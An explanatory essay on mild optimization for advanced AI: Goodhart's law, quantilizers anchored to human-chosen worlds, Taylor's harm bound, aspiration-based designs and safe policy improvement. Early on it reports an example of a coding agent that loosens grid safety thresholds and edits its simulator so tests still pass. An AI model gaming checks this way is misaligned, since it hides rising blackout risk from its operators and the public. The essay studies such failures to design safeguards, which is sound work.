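# Human-chosen worlds as the baseline for mild optimization

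## What it means to improve only modestly on human choices

Mild optimization is a family of designs for AI systems that improve an outcome while limiting how hard they search for improvement. In some of these designs, the system starts from what humans would have done and moves only a limited distance away from it. The proposal is meant mainly for superintelligence, a system more capable than humans in virtually every domain, because such a system could carry out plans far outside anything people have tried.

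Suppose a superintelligence could steer the next century, and its builders have given it a measure of how good a century is, which combines health, income, lifespan and how satisfied people say they are. Each ingredient is sensible, but people can report satisfaction out of fear or habit, or because somebody has altered their brains, and the measure scores these reports the same as reports from people who live well. This flaw hardly matters across the centuries that humans might produce by themselves, since people who report satisfaction mostly do live better. But a superintelligence chooses from a far larger set, which may include centuries in which everyone reports perfect satisfaction and nobody lives well, and these could outscore any century worth having.

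The proxy is the measure that the system optimizes, and true value is what its builders meant the proxy to capture. An option's hidden loss is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true value. Goodhart damage is the true value lost when a system optimizes a proxy that departs from true value. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. An option has its hidden loss whether or not anyone chooses it, but the damage occurs when selection favours options with large hidden losses.

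Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a smaller version of the problem. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. This kind of harm requires a competent agent, since one that did nothing would have preserved the value of the power company's existing human practice, and one that acted at random would probably have caused only minor disruptions.

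### Why the error gathers at the top

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a text generator with three possible outputs to show how a proxy can be informative in general but misleading where accuracy matters most. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to true value and 40% to an irrelevant feature on which the rare third output scores very highly. The hidden loss is the proxy minus true value, so it is negative where the proxy understates an option's value.

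| Output | How often the generator produces it | True value | Proxy | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Proxy and true value rise together over the generator's ordinary output, because A scores higher than B on both and C is rare. A random draw has an average true value of 0.743. A system that picks the output with the highest proxy score always picks C, which has a true value of 0.4.

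*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the proxy as true value plus random noise. An option can score very high because its true value is high, because noise raised its score, or both. Selecting the highest-scoring options therefore also selects for larger errors, even when the errors average out over the whole set.

How much harm follows depends on how often extreme errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between proxy and true value changes among the top-scoring options when errors are independent of true value. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection narrows, so selection stays useful for a long time. If they follow a power law, where huge deviations are rare but not negligible, the correlation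 can turn negative when the errors have a thicker tail than true value. A higher score then means a worse result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from the thick-tailed cases. If proxy and true value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. When true value has the heavier tail, optimization keeps helping, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes in its summary of such results. Designers can't determine the tail of the errors from ordinary cases, because those cases contain few extremes.

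Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and true value fails. One is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors, as when a coach drafts basketball players by height alone. Another is extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches conditions unlike those where people had observed the link. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately in a breeze but far too low in a storm beyond its design limits.

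Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy but the true value does not change with it, because the correlation between them had some other source. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers also tend to be long, so a model that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals manipulates the proxy. This agent need not come from outside, since a search through a large enough space is bound to include options that themselves carry out adversarial strategies, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

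Demski and Garrabrant add that these failures appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A proxy that passes every test under a weak optimizer can therefore still fail under a strong one. A Bayesian estimate can correct regressional errors by pulling each score back towards typical values. In principle it can also correct extremal errors, but this requires a prior probability distribution that accounts for the faults of proposals optimized to score well under that same prior, and they doubt that anyone could trust a prior that far. Their alternative is to keep the system among typical options, for which human choices can serve as a baseline.

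### What a human baseline is a baseline of

A human baseline is a probability distribution that represents what humans would choose. It gives high probability to ordinary human conduct and low probability to anything bizarre. The distribution can be defined over three different kinds of things.

The baseline may cover single actions, such as approving a budget or sending a message. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes this version as a set of actions, each weighted by how likely a human is to perform it. The baseline may instead cover policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation that could arise. Or it may cover whole worlds, each a full course of events such as the century in the opening example. A human-chosen world is one drawn from this last kind of baseline.

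A baseline over actions protects against different things than a baseline over worlds. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of randomness. A robot that follows a random policy falls over and lies there, which is nearly harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward over outcomes does everything in its power to reach an arbitrary state of affairs, with ruinous results, since that state may look nothing like the world people know. Similarly, a long series of actions, each of which a person might well have taken, can add up to a century that no group of people would have produced. A baseline over worlds gives such a century a low probability, but somebody has to estimate how likely whole centuries are, which is far harder than estimating what a clerk would do with the next email.

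"Human-chosen world" also has two readings. It can mean the world that human action would bring about, or the world that people would pick from a list of options. Drivers cause traffic jams every weekday, though they would never choose to have them. A forecast of human action includes those jams, along with wars, accidents and compromises that satisfied nobody. People picking from a list would avoid most of these, and they could choose a world with good things that people have failed to achieve, such as the end of a disease that no government will pay to eradicate.

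The baseline inherits human failures of coordination on the forecast reading, and the limits of human inspection on the menu reading. People who choose among descriptions of centuries judge by what the descriptions reveal, so whoever writes the menu has much influence over the result. If the menu is long enough, or if a powerful system compiles it, people's approval becomes another proxy, and the winning entries may be those with the best-hidden faults. MIRI's weighting by how likely a human is to take an action follows the forecast reading, while arguments that appeal to what people would endorse on reflection require the menu reading.

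### Mild optimization and three positions on it

A system that starts from a baseline still needs a rule for improving on it, and a limit on that rule. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, explains the aim with a system asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a maximizer keeps raising the probability that at least one car is pink, because using more resources can always raise it a little further.

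Setting a "good enough" threshold does not make a system optimize mildly. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of success also accepts a plan that consumes everything within reach to get a 99.999999% chance, or a plan to build a maximizer to do the job. Mild optimization also differs from low impact, because a system could put unlimited effort into minimizing its footprint and exploit any flaw in how its designers measured it.

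The three-output example shows how limiting optimization can help. Suppose a system ranks the generator's output by the proxy and chooses at random from the top half. It will mostly choose A, and the average true value is 0.88, compared with 0.743 for the generator alone. Choosing from the top tenth gives 0.80, choosing from the top 4% gives 0.65, which is worse than no optimization, and choosing only the very top gives 0.4. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their system maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for KL divergence from a starting distribution, which is the average, over the system's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each choice is than under the starting distribution. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some strength of optimization together beat the starting value, however little information the proxy carries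 about true value. However, the theorem's starting distribution contains uninformed policies and no humans, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the right strength in practice.

One position holds that the system should reweight what humans would choose. Its standard form is the quantilizer, designed by the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the options in the human baseline by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks among those at random according to their baseline probabilities. With q at one tenth, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the baseline, and Taylor proved a corresponding limit on expected harm. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, in which the proxy directs the system towards good results and the baseline keeps it away from strange ways of getting them. According to LessWrong's *Quantilization*,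 it remains more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Under conservative policy improvement, a system follows a trusted human policy and departs from it only where it can show that the departure does not make things worse. On the energy grid, such a system would keep the operators' safety thresholds until it had good evidence that different ones were at least as safe. A quantilizer, by contrast, shifts probability towards high-scoring options without requiring such evidence. Marklund and colleagues note that developers of language models already use a looser relative of the conservative approach when they train a model by reinforcement while keeping it close to its pretrained version. This limits the size of the change but does not require proof that the change helps.

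Others reject the anchor because they think it gives up too much. The *Mild optimization* entry observes that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable given the way things are going, a quantilizer would apparently aim to fall short of them. Suppose a flourishing century has one chance in a million under the human baseline. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% can raise that to at most one in ten thousand. Critics can hold this position without thinking the proxy is correct, as long as they think that the anchor's lost benefits outweigh the Goodhart damage it prevents and that designers would do more good by working on a better proxy or on other safeguards.

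### Where the positions part

A limit on how much probabilities can increase still allows the risk already in the baseline to be multiplied, so the same limit can give ample protection or almost none, depending on the size of that risk. If a few human-chosen worlds combine high scores with enormous hidden losses, even a tenfold increase in their probability may be too much. Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the average error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

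The next disagreement concerns learned models of humans. Nobody can write out the probability of every human action by hand, let alone of every possible century of human history. In practice the baseline would come from an imitator, a model that predicts what a human would do, so the system would draw on the imitator's mistakes as well as people's actual habits.

A system that may double the probability of an option once has little room to do harm, but if it may do so at each of ten successive steps, it can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely as before. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own restraint when it improves itself or builds a successor.

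Finally, someone has to decide whose choices form the baseline, what those people know, whether they act alone or together, and whether the baseline covers actions, policies or worlds. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the baseline, which supplies no human judgment by itself. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) apply, among other decision rules, to a quantilizer whose baseline treats every outcome as equally likely.

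## The case for choosing among the better human-chosen worlds

Builders who distrust a proxy can try to correct it before they deploy the system. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate the corrected proxy would have to be. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, each with a human value between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values on no more than a fixed share of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, allowing even one mis-scored state means that a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee. Such a proxy drives human value to its minimum as the agent's optimizing power grows. Each state that people do regard as perfect raises the number of tolerable errors by about one. These results show when a catastrophic proxy is possible, but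 not how often training would produce one.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to one train turning unnecessarily, depending on which one turns, and 0 to both turning, because the trains then collide. The agent agrees about the first three settings but gives the collision a value of 1.0, so if it maximizes, it crashes the trains despite being right about three quarters of the settings. A junction with twenty switches has more than a million settings, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still crash the trains. They conclude that builders should limit optimization instead of relying on training alone, and they name quantilizers as a design that does so.

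The test in this model counts every state equally, whereas Jessica Taylor's argument for quantilizers weights each state by how likely people are to choose it. Human signallers almost never send two trains into each other, so a mistake about collisions does little harm as long as the system stays fairly close to what signallers do.

### How a quantilizer chooses

To find the top fraction q, a quantilizer works down its ranking, adding up baseline probabilities until the total reaches q. It then multiplies the probabilities it has kept by 1/q so that they add up to one. Often an option straddles the cutoff, or several options tie there. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a formula that divides the remaining probability among the tied options in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With q = 1 the quantilizer is an imitator, because it reproduces the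 baseline, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the options people might conceivably choose.

Suppose human signallers leave both trains on the straight track 90% of the time and cause a collision once in a thousand times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then behave as follows.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's score | Human signallers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
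| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 99% |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 6% | 0% |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.9% | 0% |
| Both turn and collide | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1% |

The average human value rises from 0.868 under the signallers to 0.891 under the quantilizer, while a maximizer with the same faulty scores gets 0. The quantilizer improves on the signallers by eliminating needless turns, which the agent scores correctly, but it also increases collisions tenfold. With q = 0.01, the chance of a collision would be 10% and the average value would be 0.81, which is worse than under the signallers alone.

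### Why the harm can grow only so much

Let P(w) be the baseline probability of an option w, and let Q(w) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. An option below the cut has Q(w) = 0. An option above the cut has Q(w) = P(w)/q, because the quantilizer keeps all of its probability and scales it up. An option at the cut keeps all or part of its probability, so it gets P(w)/q or less. In every case Q(w) ≤ P(w)/q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline.

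Let c(w) be the hidden loss of option w, and assume it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is the sum of Q(w)c(w) over all options. Replacing each Q(w) with P(w)/q cannot make this sum smaller, and the new sum is 1/q times the expected hidden loss under the baseline. At the junction, the collision has a hidden loss of 1 and the other settings have none, so the signallers' average is 0.001 and the quantilizer's can be at most 0.01. It reaches that limit because the agent ranks the collision highest.

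Neither step uses any information about how the proxy goes wrong, so the builders don't have to list its faults or recognize bad options. The limit is also the same however good the system is at finding high scores. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe without inspecting any, but someone who looks for the most extreme apple may pick the rotten one. If the heap holds a thousand apples and the picker chooses at random from the hundred that look best, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1%.

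The assumption that hidden losses are never negative matters because it excludes hidden gains, where an option is better than its score. Such gains can offset large losses and make the average loss look small.

### The best guarantee available

Limiting added harm is easy, since a system that copies the baseline adds none. Taylor's stronger result is that quantilizing gives the most improvement for a given limit on harm.

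Suppose the builders know only that the average hidden loss under the baseline is at most k. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a reason they might know this. If a teacher leaves a required behaviour out of the instructions, it should still show up in the teacher's own conduct. Builders might never think to write "don't alter people's brains to make them report satisfaction", but people hardly ever do that, so the omission adds little to the average hidden loss.

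Suppose a rule for choosing, whether or not it is a quantilizer, raises one option's probability over the baseline by a factor of t, and raises no other option's by more. For all the builders know, that option could carry the entire hidden loss. If its baseline probability is p, its hidden loss could be as large as k/p without pushing the baseline average above k. The rule chooses it with probability tp, so the rule's expected hidden loss would be tk. Therefore, no one can guarantee more than the rule's average proxy score minus tk.

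This reduces the problem to getting the highest average score without multiplying any option's probability by more than t. The solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, which multiplies the probabilities of the best-scoring options by t, continues down the ranking until the total reaches 1, and gives the rest zero probability. Its guaranteed true value is its average proxy score minus k/q, and no other rule can guarantee more than a quantilizer with the best q.

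Rules that look equally cautious can fail badly by this standard. *When to Use Quantilization* (Carey, 2019) considers a system that adds a bonus for probable actions to the proxy and then picks the action with the highest total. The bonus favours ordinary actions, but the system still chooses a single action with certainty. If that action had one chance in a million under the baseline, the system has made it a million times as likely, and its worst-case hidden loss is a million times k. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random among many actions.

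A penalty on KL divergence also leads to a random choice, but it limits only an average, so single options can still become far more likely than under the baseline. Suppose proxy scores across the baseline follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an average score of about 1.75. A system with a KL penalty that reaches the same average makes an option with a score of 4 about 240 times as likely as the baseline does, compared with ten times for the quantilizer. Yet the penalized system's KL divergence from the baseline is lower, at 1.54 against the quantilizer's 2.30. A commenter on *Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* (Gillen, 2023) pointed out that nearly every method of restraining a system, including the KL penalty, is optimal under some assumption about its errors. Taylor's theorem shows that quantilizers are the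 best choice for builders who know only a limit on the average hidden loss, but builders who know more about where the errors lie can do better.

### From actions to whole worlds

The proof works for any kind of option, so it also covers a baseline over whole worlds. With that baseline, the proxy scores each century as a whole, and the system draws one from the best-scoring tenth and brings it about.

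This version of the argument relies on people knowing a good deal about the kinds of world that human choice produces. Some are dreadful, but few look splendid but are actually terrible, because hiding harm on that scale usually takes more skill and coordination than people have. A sensible proxy should therefore be roughly right about such worlds on average. A system can make the best-scoring worlds up to ten times as likely, and the misjudged ones also become at most ten times as likely, even if the system can't identify them. Since the system draws a whole century at once, this limit also covers harms that arise from a combination of harmless-looking decisions, and the factor of ten doesn't multiply from one decision to the next.

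Suppose, however, that 2% of human-chosen worlds hide a disaster, such as a slow loss of political freedom that surveys miss. In the worst case, all of these worlds score in the top tenth and make up a fifth of it, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a 20% chance of choosing one. If disasters were equally common at every score, the chance would stay at 2%, and if they all scored badly, it would be zero. A maximizer has no such limit, because it chooses the highest-scoring world even if that world hides a disaster. But a 20% chance of disaster is still a weak argument for quantilizing. With q = 0.5 the limit falls to 4%, and with q = 0.02 it reaches 100% and offers no protection. To keep q = 0.1 and a limit of 1%, the builders would need a baseline in which only one world in a thousand hides a disaster.

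The guarantee can also help us choose q. Suppose again that proxy scores across human-chosen worlds are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the average hidden loss is at most k = 0.05. The average human-chosen world then looks better than it is by at most 0.05 standard deviations.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
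| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

Going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds less than one point to the average score, while the possible hidden loss grows by 4.5 points. Scores in the tail of a normal distribution rise slowly as selection narrows, but the factor 1/q rises quickly. The best setting in this example is about q = 0.105, which guarantees 1.26. The builders can find it by starting with a narrow selection and widening it gradually. Each new slice of worlds raises the guarantee as long as those worlds score higher than the current guarantee, so the builders should stop when the next worlds' score equals the guarantee.

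A mistake about k can eliminate these gains. If the builders choose q = 0.1 because they believe k is 0.05, but it is really 0.2, their guarantee falls from 1.25 to −0.25. With the correct k, they would have chosen q of about 0.31 and had a guarantee of 0.49. Once k exceeds about 0.40, no value of q guarantees a result above zero, the average proxy score of a human-chosen world. Taylor's analysis allows for such cases by having the system act only when some quantilizer guarantees a better result than doing nothing.

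Quantilizing is worthwhile when the baseline contains fairly common worlds that score much better than average. If every human-chosen world has nearly the same score, moving away from the baseline risks hidden loss for almost no gain, so imitation is best. *When to Use Quantilization* adds some conditions for real tasks. Doing better than a human by a small factor must be enough for the task, and everything important must appear either in the proxy or in what the human demonstrators do. The system must also not reduce the frequency of enormous benefits that the proxy misses. Carey considers it undecided whether any realistic and pivotal task meets these conditions.

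### Modest means and modest ends

A system can make a small improvement by extreme means, which is why modesty is measured here by probabilities rather than by the size of the improvement. MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. Asking for only a 1% reduction doesn't rule out this method, because it works as well for 1% as for 50%. Similarly, a system could raise reported life satisfaction slightly by drugging a few towns.

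A large improvement may not require unusual actions. Vaccination campaigns have saved enormous numbers of lives through work that doctors and governments already knew how to do. If the baseline gives a well-run campaign a reasonable probability, a quantilizer can choose it, however large the benefit. A rule that limits the size of improvements would exclude the same campaign.

Gillen connects this with a measure of optimization power that counts how many times a search has halved the set of possibilities. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has halved it about ten times. If the baseline describes human actions, the quantilizer's choices resemble those of roughly the best person in a thousand, though Gillen warns against trusting this comparison very far. It does show how a quantilizer is modest, since the most successful person in a thousand may achieve a great deal, but by human means.

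MIRI also describes a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, in which the limit applies only within a chosen domain. For example, a medical system might be free to change how hospitals treat cancer while keeping its influence over elections close to the human baseline. This could preserve more of the benefits of maximizing, if the builders identify the dangerous domains.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in their aspiration-based designs. The user gives the system a set of acceptable results, called an aspiration, instead of a proxy to maximize. For example, an aspiration might require a spaceship to arrive near a given point in a week's time, with an expected error below a stated distance and almost no remaining speed. In the mathematical version, the system tracks several measures at once and must make their expected totals fall within the target set.

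To meet a target on average, the system works out which totals it can still reach from each situation, then sets a target for whichever situation comes next. Suppose a delivery system aims to deliver ten parcels on average and is equally likely to find the road open or closed after its first move. If both totals are achievable, it might aim for twelve parcels if the road is open and eight if it is closed, which keeps the average at ten. Computation grows in proportion to the number of possible steps between situations, whereas a quantilizer that ranked complete policies would have to rank a number of them that grows exponentially.

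Usually many plans meet the same aspiration, and the designers apply separate safety criteria to choose among them, such as how much a plan changes the world, how novel the behaviour is, and how much power the system gains. Heitzig and colleagues prefer such criteria to random choice because dangerous ways of reaching a goal may not be rare enough for random choice to avoid them. This objection is strong against a quantilizer whose baseline treats all plans as equally likely, but weaker against a human baseline, which gives most dangerous plans a low probability before selection begins.

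An aspiration limits what the system tries to achieve and leaves the choice of method to the safety criteria. A critic of the project argued that a system whose goal was to make only a few trillion paperclips could still decide to remove people who might interfere. Heitzig and colleagues reply that such a system should reject tasks that conflict with other people's goals, perhaps with a human jury to approve its plans, and they present aspirations as one possibly necessary part of a safe design. A quantilizer instead keeps its methods close to human practice without anyone having to define "novel" or "powerful", but it has no other safeguard if the baseline contains too many bad methods. A system could combine the two ideas by drawing plans from a human baseline and keeping those that meet a target. This would make both its ends and its means modest, and the limit on probability ratios would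 still apply if plans that meet the target made up a large enough share of the baseline.

### Setting q from theory

Everything so far assumes that someone has chosen q well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) took the threshold of its quantilizing agent as given and left open whether an agent could adjust it from experience. Gillen proposes calculating the amount of optimization from evidence about how reliable the proxy is.

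Gillen objects that builders don't know the hidden loss or how much of it would be too much. He therefore starts with a proxy that gives a probability distribution over each policy's possible true values, narrow where the evidence is good and wide elsewhere. The builders can test these distributions on policies whose true value they know, with a larger penalty the less probability a distribution gave to the correct value. If the test cases were held back from training, standard statistical methods can turn the average penalty on them into a generalization bound, which is a ceiling on the average penalty across ordinary policies, including ones outside the training data.

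Taylor's two-step proof then applies to the penalty in place of the hidden loss. Gillen shifts the penalties so that none is negative, and their average over the policies the system chooses can then be at most 1/q times the ceiling. This bound limits how far the true values of the chosen policies can be from the estimates. For each way of choosing policies, the system finds the worst assignment of true values that the bound allows, and it picks the way of choosing whose worst case is best. As the proxy becomes more reliable, the ceiling falls and the system may optimize harder.

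The result is often an ordinary quantilizer, but in some cases the system also leaves out the very top of the ranking, because the estimates there are too noisy to trust. This improves on the junction quantilizer, which went wrong at the top of the ranking by making the collision ten times as likely. To leave out the top, the system needs to know that its estimates are worse there. If the builders have only a limit on the average distance between proxy and true value, as in one of Taylor's versions, the best rule is always a quantilizer.

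Gillen demonstrated the method only on artificial examples, with an invented distribution of values and an invented ceiling more than ten times the actual average loss. He chose a loose ceiling because theoretical ones tend to be loose. For example, one published bound on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier is about 16%, while the estimated true error is 1.8%. In the example with normally distributed scores, a tenfold overestimate would raise k from 0.05 to 0.5 and eliminate the positive guarantee, which had been 1.25.

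The difficulty is more basic for whole worlds. The held-back test cases must have known true values and resemble the cases where the builders will rely on the result. A company can collect a few thousand completed tasks and ask people how well each one went, but nobody has a collection of completed centuries with reliable values, and there is only one actual history. Gillen's method is much better suited to his own narrower aim than to choosing among whole worlds. He wants an assistant that runs an experiment or solves a mathematical problem while builders look for a more permanent solution.

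Commercial pressure is another problem. A commenter on Gillen's post observed that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize slightly harder, with little extra damage each time, until it has passed the point of serious harm. Gillen agreed, but thought a calculated q might be a little less tempting to tamper with than one picked by hand. The temptation is real, since *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, already rejects limits of this kind because they reduce performance too much.

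### Approximating a quantilizer by sampling

A quantilizer needs a source of samples from the baseline rather than a ranked list of every human-chosen world, which no one could produce. A commenter on *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* describes the easiest method, which is to draw N options, score them with the proxy, and either take the best one or choose at random among the top few.

The limit on probability ratios still holds with this shortcut. Suppose the system draws 100 worlds and picks at random from the best ten. A world with baseline probability p appears in the sample 100p times on average, and each appearance has at most a one in ten chance of being the final choice. Its probability of being chosen is therefore at most 10p, just as with an exact quantilizer at q = 0.1. Sampling doesn't reduce safety, and it lowers performance only slightly, from an average score of 1.75 to about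 1.73 in the normal example.

Taking the single best of ten samples has the same limit of ten but performs worse, as Taylor's optimality result would lead us to expect. Its average score is 1.54, so with k = 0.05 it guarantees 1.04, compared with 1.25 for the exact quantilizer. It does worse because sometimes all ten samples are mediocre, and the system then has to choose a mediocre world.

Sampling takes more computation as q shrinks. To approximate the top thousandth well, a system must generate and score several thousand worlds. For much smaller fractions it would need directed search, for which the simple argument about appearances in a sample no longer holds. Long plans are also difficult because a system has to react to events and can't draw its whole future at once. Gillen suggests that it draw a plan piece by piece, with the probabilities for each action depending on the actions before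 it, so that the pieces together follow the distribution for the complete plan. In principle this preserves the limit on whole plans. A commenter doubted that real systems could calculate these step-by-step probabilities exactly, and an approximation might let individually likely actions add up to an unlikely plan.

There is also no established way to train a large model to be a quantilizer. A contributor to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this an open problem. Carey built small quantilizers for three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. He recorded or collected human play, ranked the recordings by a deliberately faulty proxy, and trained networks to imitate the better-scoring ones. In all three tasks, these quantilizers got a higher true score than a system trained to maximize the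 proxy. They substantially outperformed plain imitation of all the recordings only with the hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. At the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey points out that the theoretical guarantee covers an exact quantilizer with access to the true baseline, whereas his networks learned an imperfect copy of the human behaviour from a finite set of recordings.

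## The case for departing from human policy only where improvement is shown

A quantilizer limits the harm it can add, but it can still do worse than plain imitation, as it did on two of Carey's three tasks. Conservative policy improvement is meant to prevent this by requiring evidence of improvement before the system departs from human policy.

The methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Researchers in that field call the problem safe policy improvement. They study it because organizations such as hospitals and power companies already have policies that work reasonably well, and their managers want some assurance before replacing them with untested ones.

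### Mixing a little of a new policy into the old

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced conservative policy iteration to correct a weakness in the usual way of improving a policy, which is to estimate the value of each action under the current policy and then switch to the highest-rated action in every state. If those estimates are wrong by at most ε, and a reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step into the future, the switch can lower performance by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε when γ = 0.9.

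Small changes are safer because the estimates describe what happens under the old policy. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that these estimates also predict a new policy's performance well if both policies lead to similar situations, as similar policies usually do. Conservative policy iteration therefore follows the new policy only a fraction α of the time and the old policy otherwise.

Let A be the new policy's advantage, which is the average amount by which its actions beat the old policy's across the situations that the old policy reaches. Let R be the largest possible reward. Kakade and Langford show that performance rises by at least

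α/(1 − γ) × (A − 2αR/(1 − γ)).

The subtracted term accounts for the new situations that the mixture will reach. Setting α = (1 − γ)A/4R maximizes the expression and guarantees a gain of A²/8R. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and A = 0.1, the system would follow the new policy 0.25% of the time, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125. It then looks for another policy to mix in, and it stops when the estimated advantage is too small to distinguish from error. The new policy has to choose better actions on average, but not in every situation.

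This guarantee depends on trial runs that start from situations the builders choose, and the gain is an average over those starting points. That average could rise while performance from the situation people are actually in falls, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update can't always improve both. Nobody can restart a country from a chosen situation, so in practice the trials would run in a simulator with errors of its own. Large problems also require approximate value estimates, and *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that no version of conservative policy iteration yet guarantees improvement at every step when it uses them.

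Mixing a new policy into the human policy with a small weight α does not keep probability ratios small. If people take some action once in a million times and the new policy always takes it, a mixture with α = 0.0025 makes the action about 2,500 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would make it at most ten times as likely. The mixture is safe only if the estimated advantage is right, whereas the quantilizer's limit holds even if the proxy is badly wrong.

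### Comparing both policies under the same conditions

When builders have only a rough model of the effects of actions, they can ask how a new policy would do in the worst case that fits the data. The standard test accepts the new policy if its worst case beats the old policy's best case. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, show that this test can reject an obvious improvement.

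In one example, the old policy's total is either 10 or −10, depending on unknown conditions. The new policy does the same thing under those conditions but earns 1 more beforehand, so its total is either 11 or −9. The standard test rejects the new policy because it compares that policy's worst total, −9, with the old policy's best, 10. But the conditions are the same under either policy, so the new policy is better by exactly 1 in both cases.

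For each candidate policy, the method subtracts the old policy's result from the candidate's in every model of the consequences that fits the data. It then chooses the candidate whose smallest difference is largest. Keeping the old policy gives a difference of zero in every model, so the chosen policy must do at least as well as the old one in all of them, including the true model if it is among them.

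Sometimes the best choice is random. Suppose one action gains 1 under one model and nothing under another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an average gain of one half under either model.

Finding the best policy by this standard is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the model as exact wherever the old policy acts. They tested it on a simplified model of customers using a website and on using a battery to buy and sell electricity as prices change. When data were scarce, a policy chosen as if the model were accurate could be much worse than the old one. The approximation improved on the old policy and gave the best results in most of the battery tests.

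The assumption behind the approximation fits a single fixed routine better than human conduct. If the old policy takes each available action some of the time, treating the model as exact for all of them leaves no uncertainty to guard against. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, make this criticism and propose a simpler method.

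### Copying people where the data are thin

Baseline bootstrapping counts how often each action appears in the records for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the system keeps the human probability for that action. It may redistribute the remaining probability among the actions with enough data. Suppose grid operators respond to an alarm by reducing the load 70% of the time, rerouting power 20% of the time and shutting a line down 10% of the time. If the records contain too few shutdowns, the system must still shut the line down 10% of the time, but it may move the remaining 90% to whichever of the other two responses works better.

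Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the human one by at most a calculable margin. In their main experiment, a simulated agent crossed a five-by-five grid where its moves sometimes took it in an unintended direction. The baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the test 100,000 times with different data and looked at the worst 1% of results. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the average but often produced catastrophic policies, because an action that had succeeded by luck once or twice in the records looked excellent. Baseline bootstrapping stayed close to or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of results.

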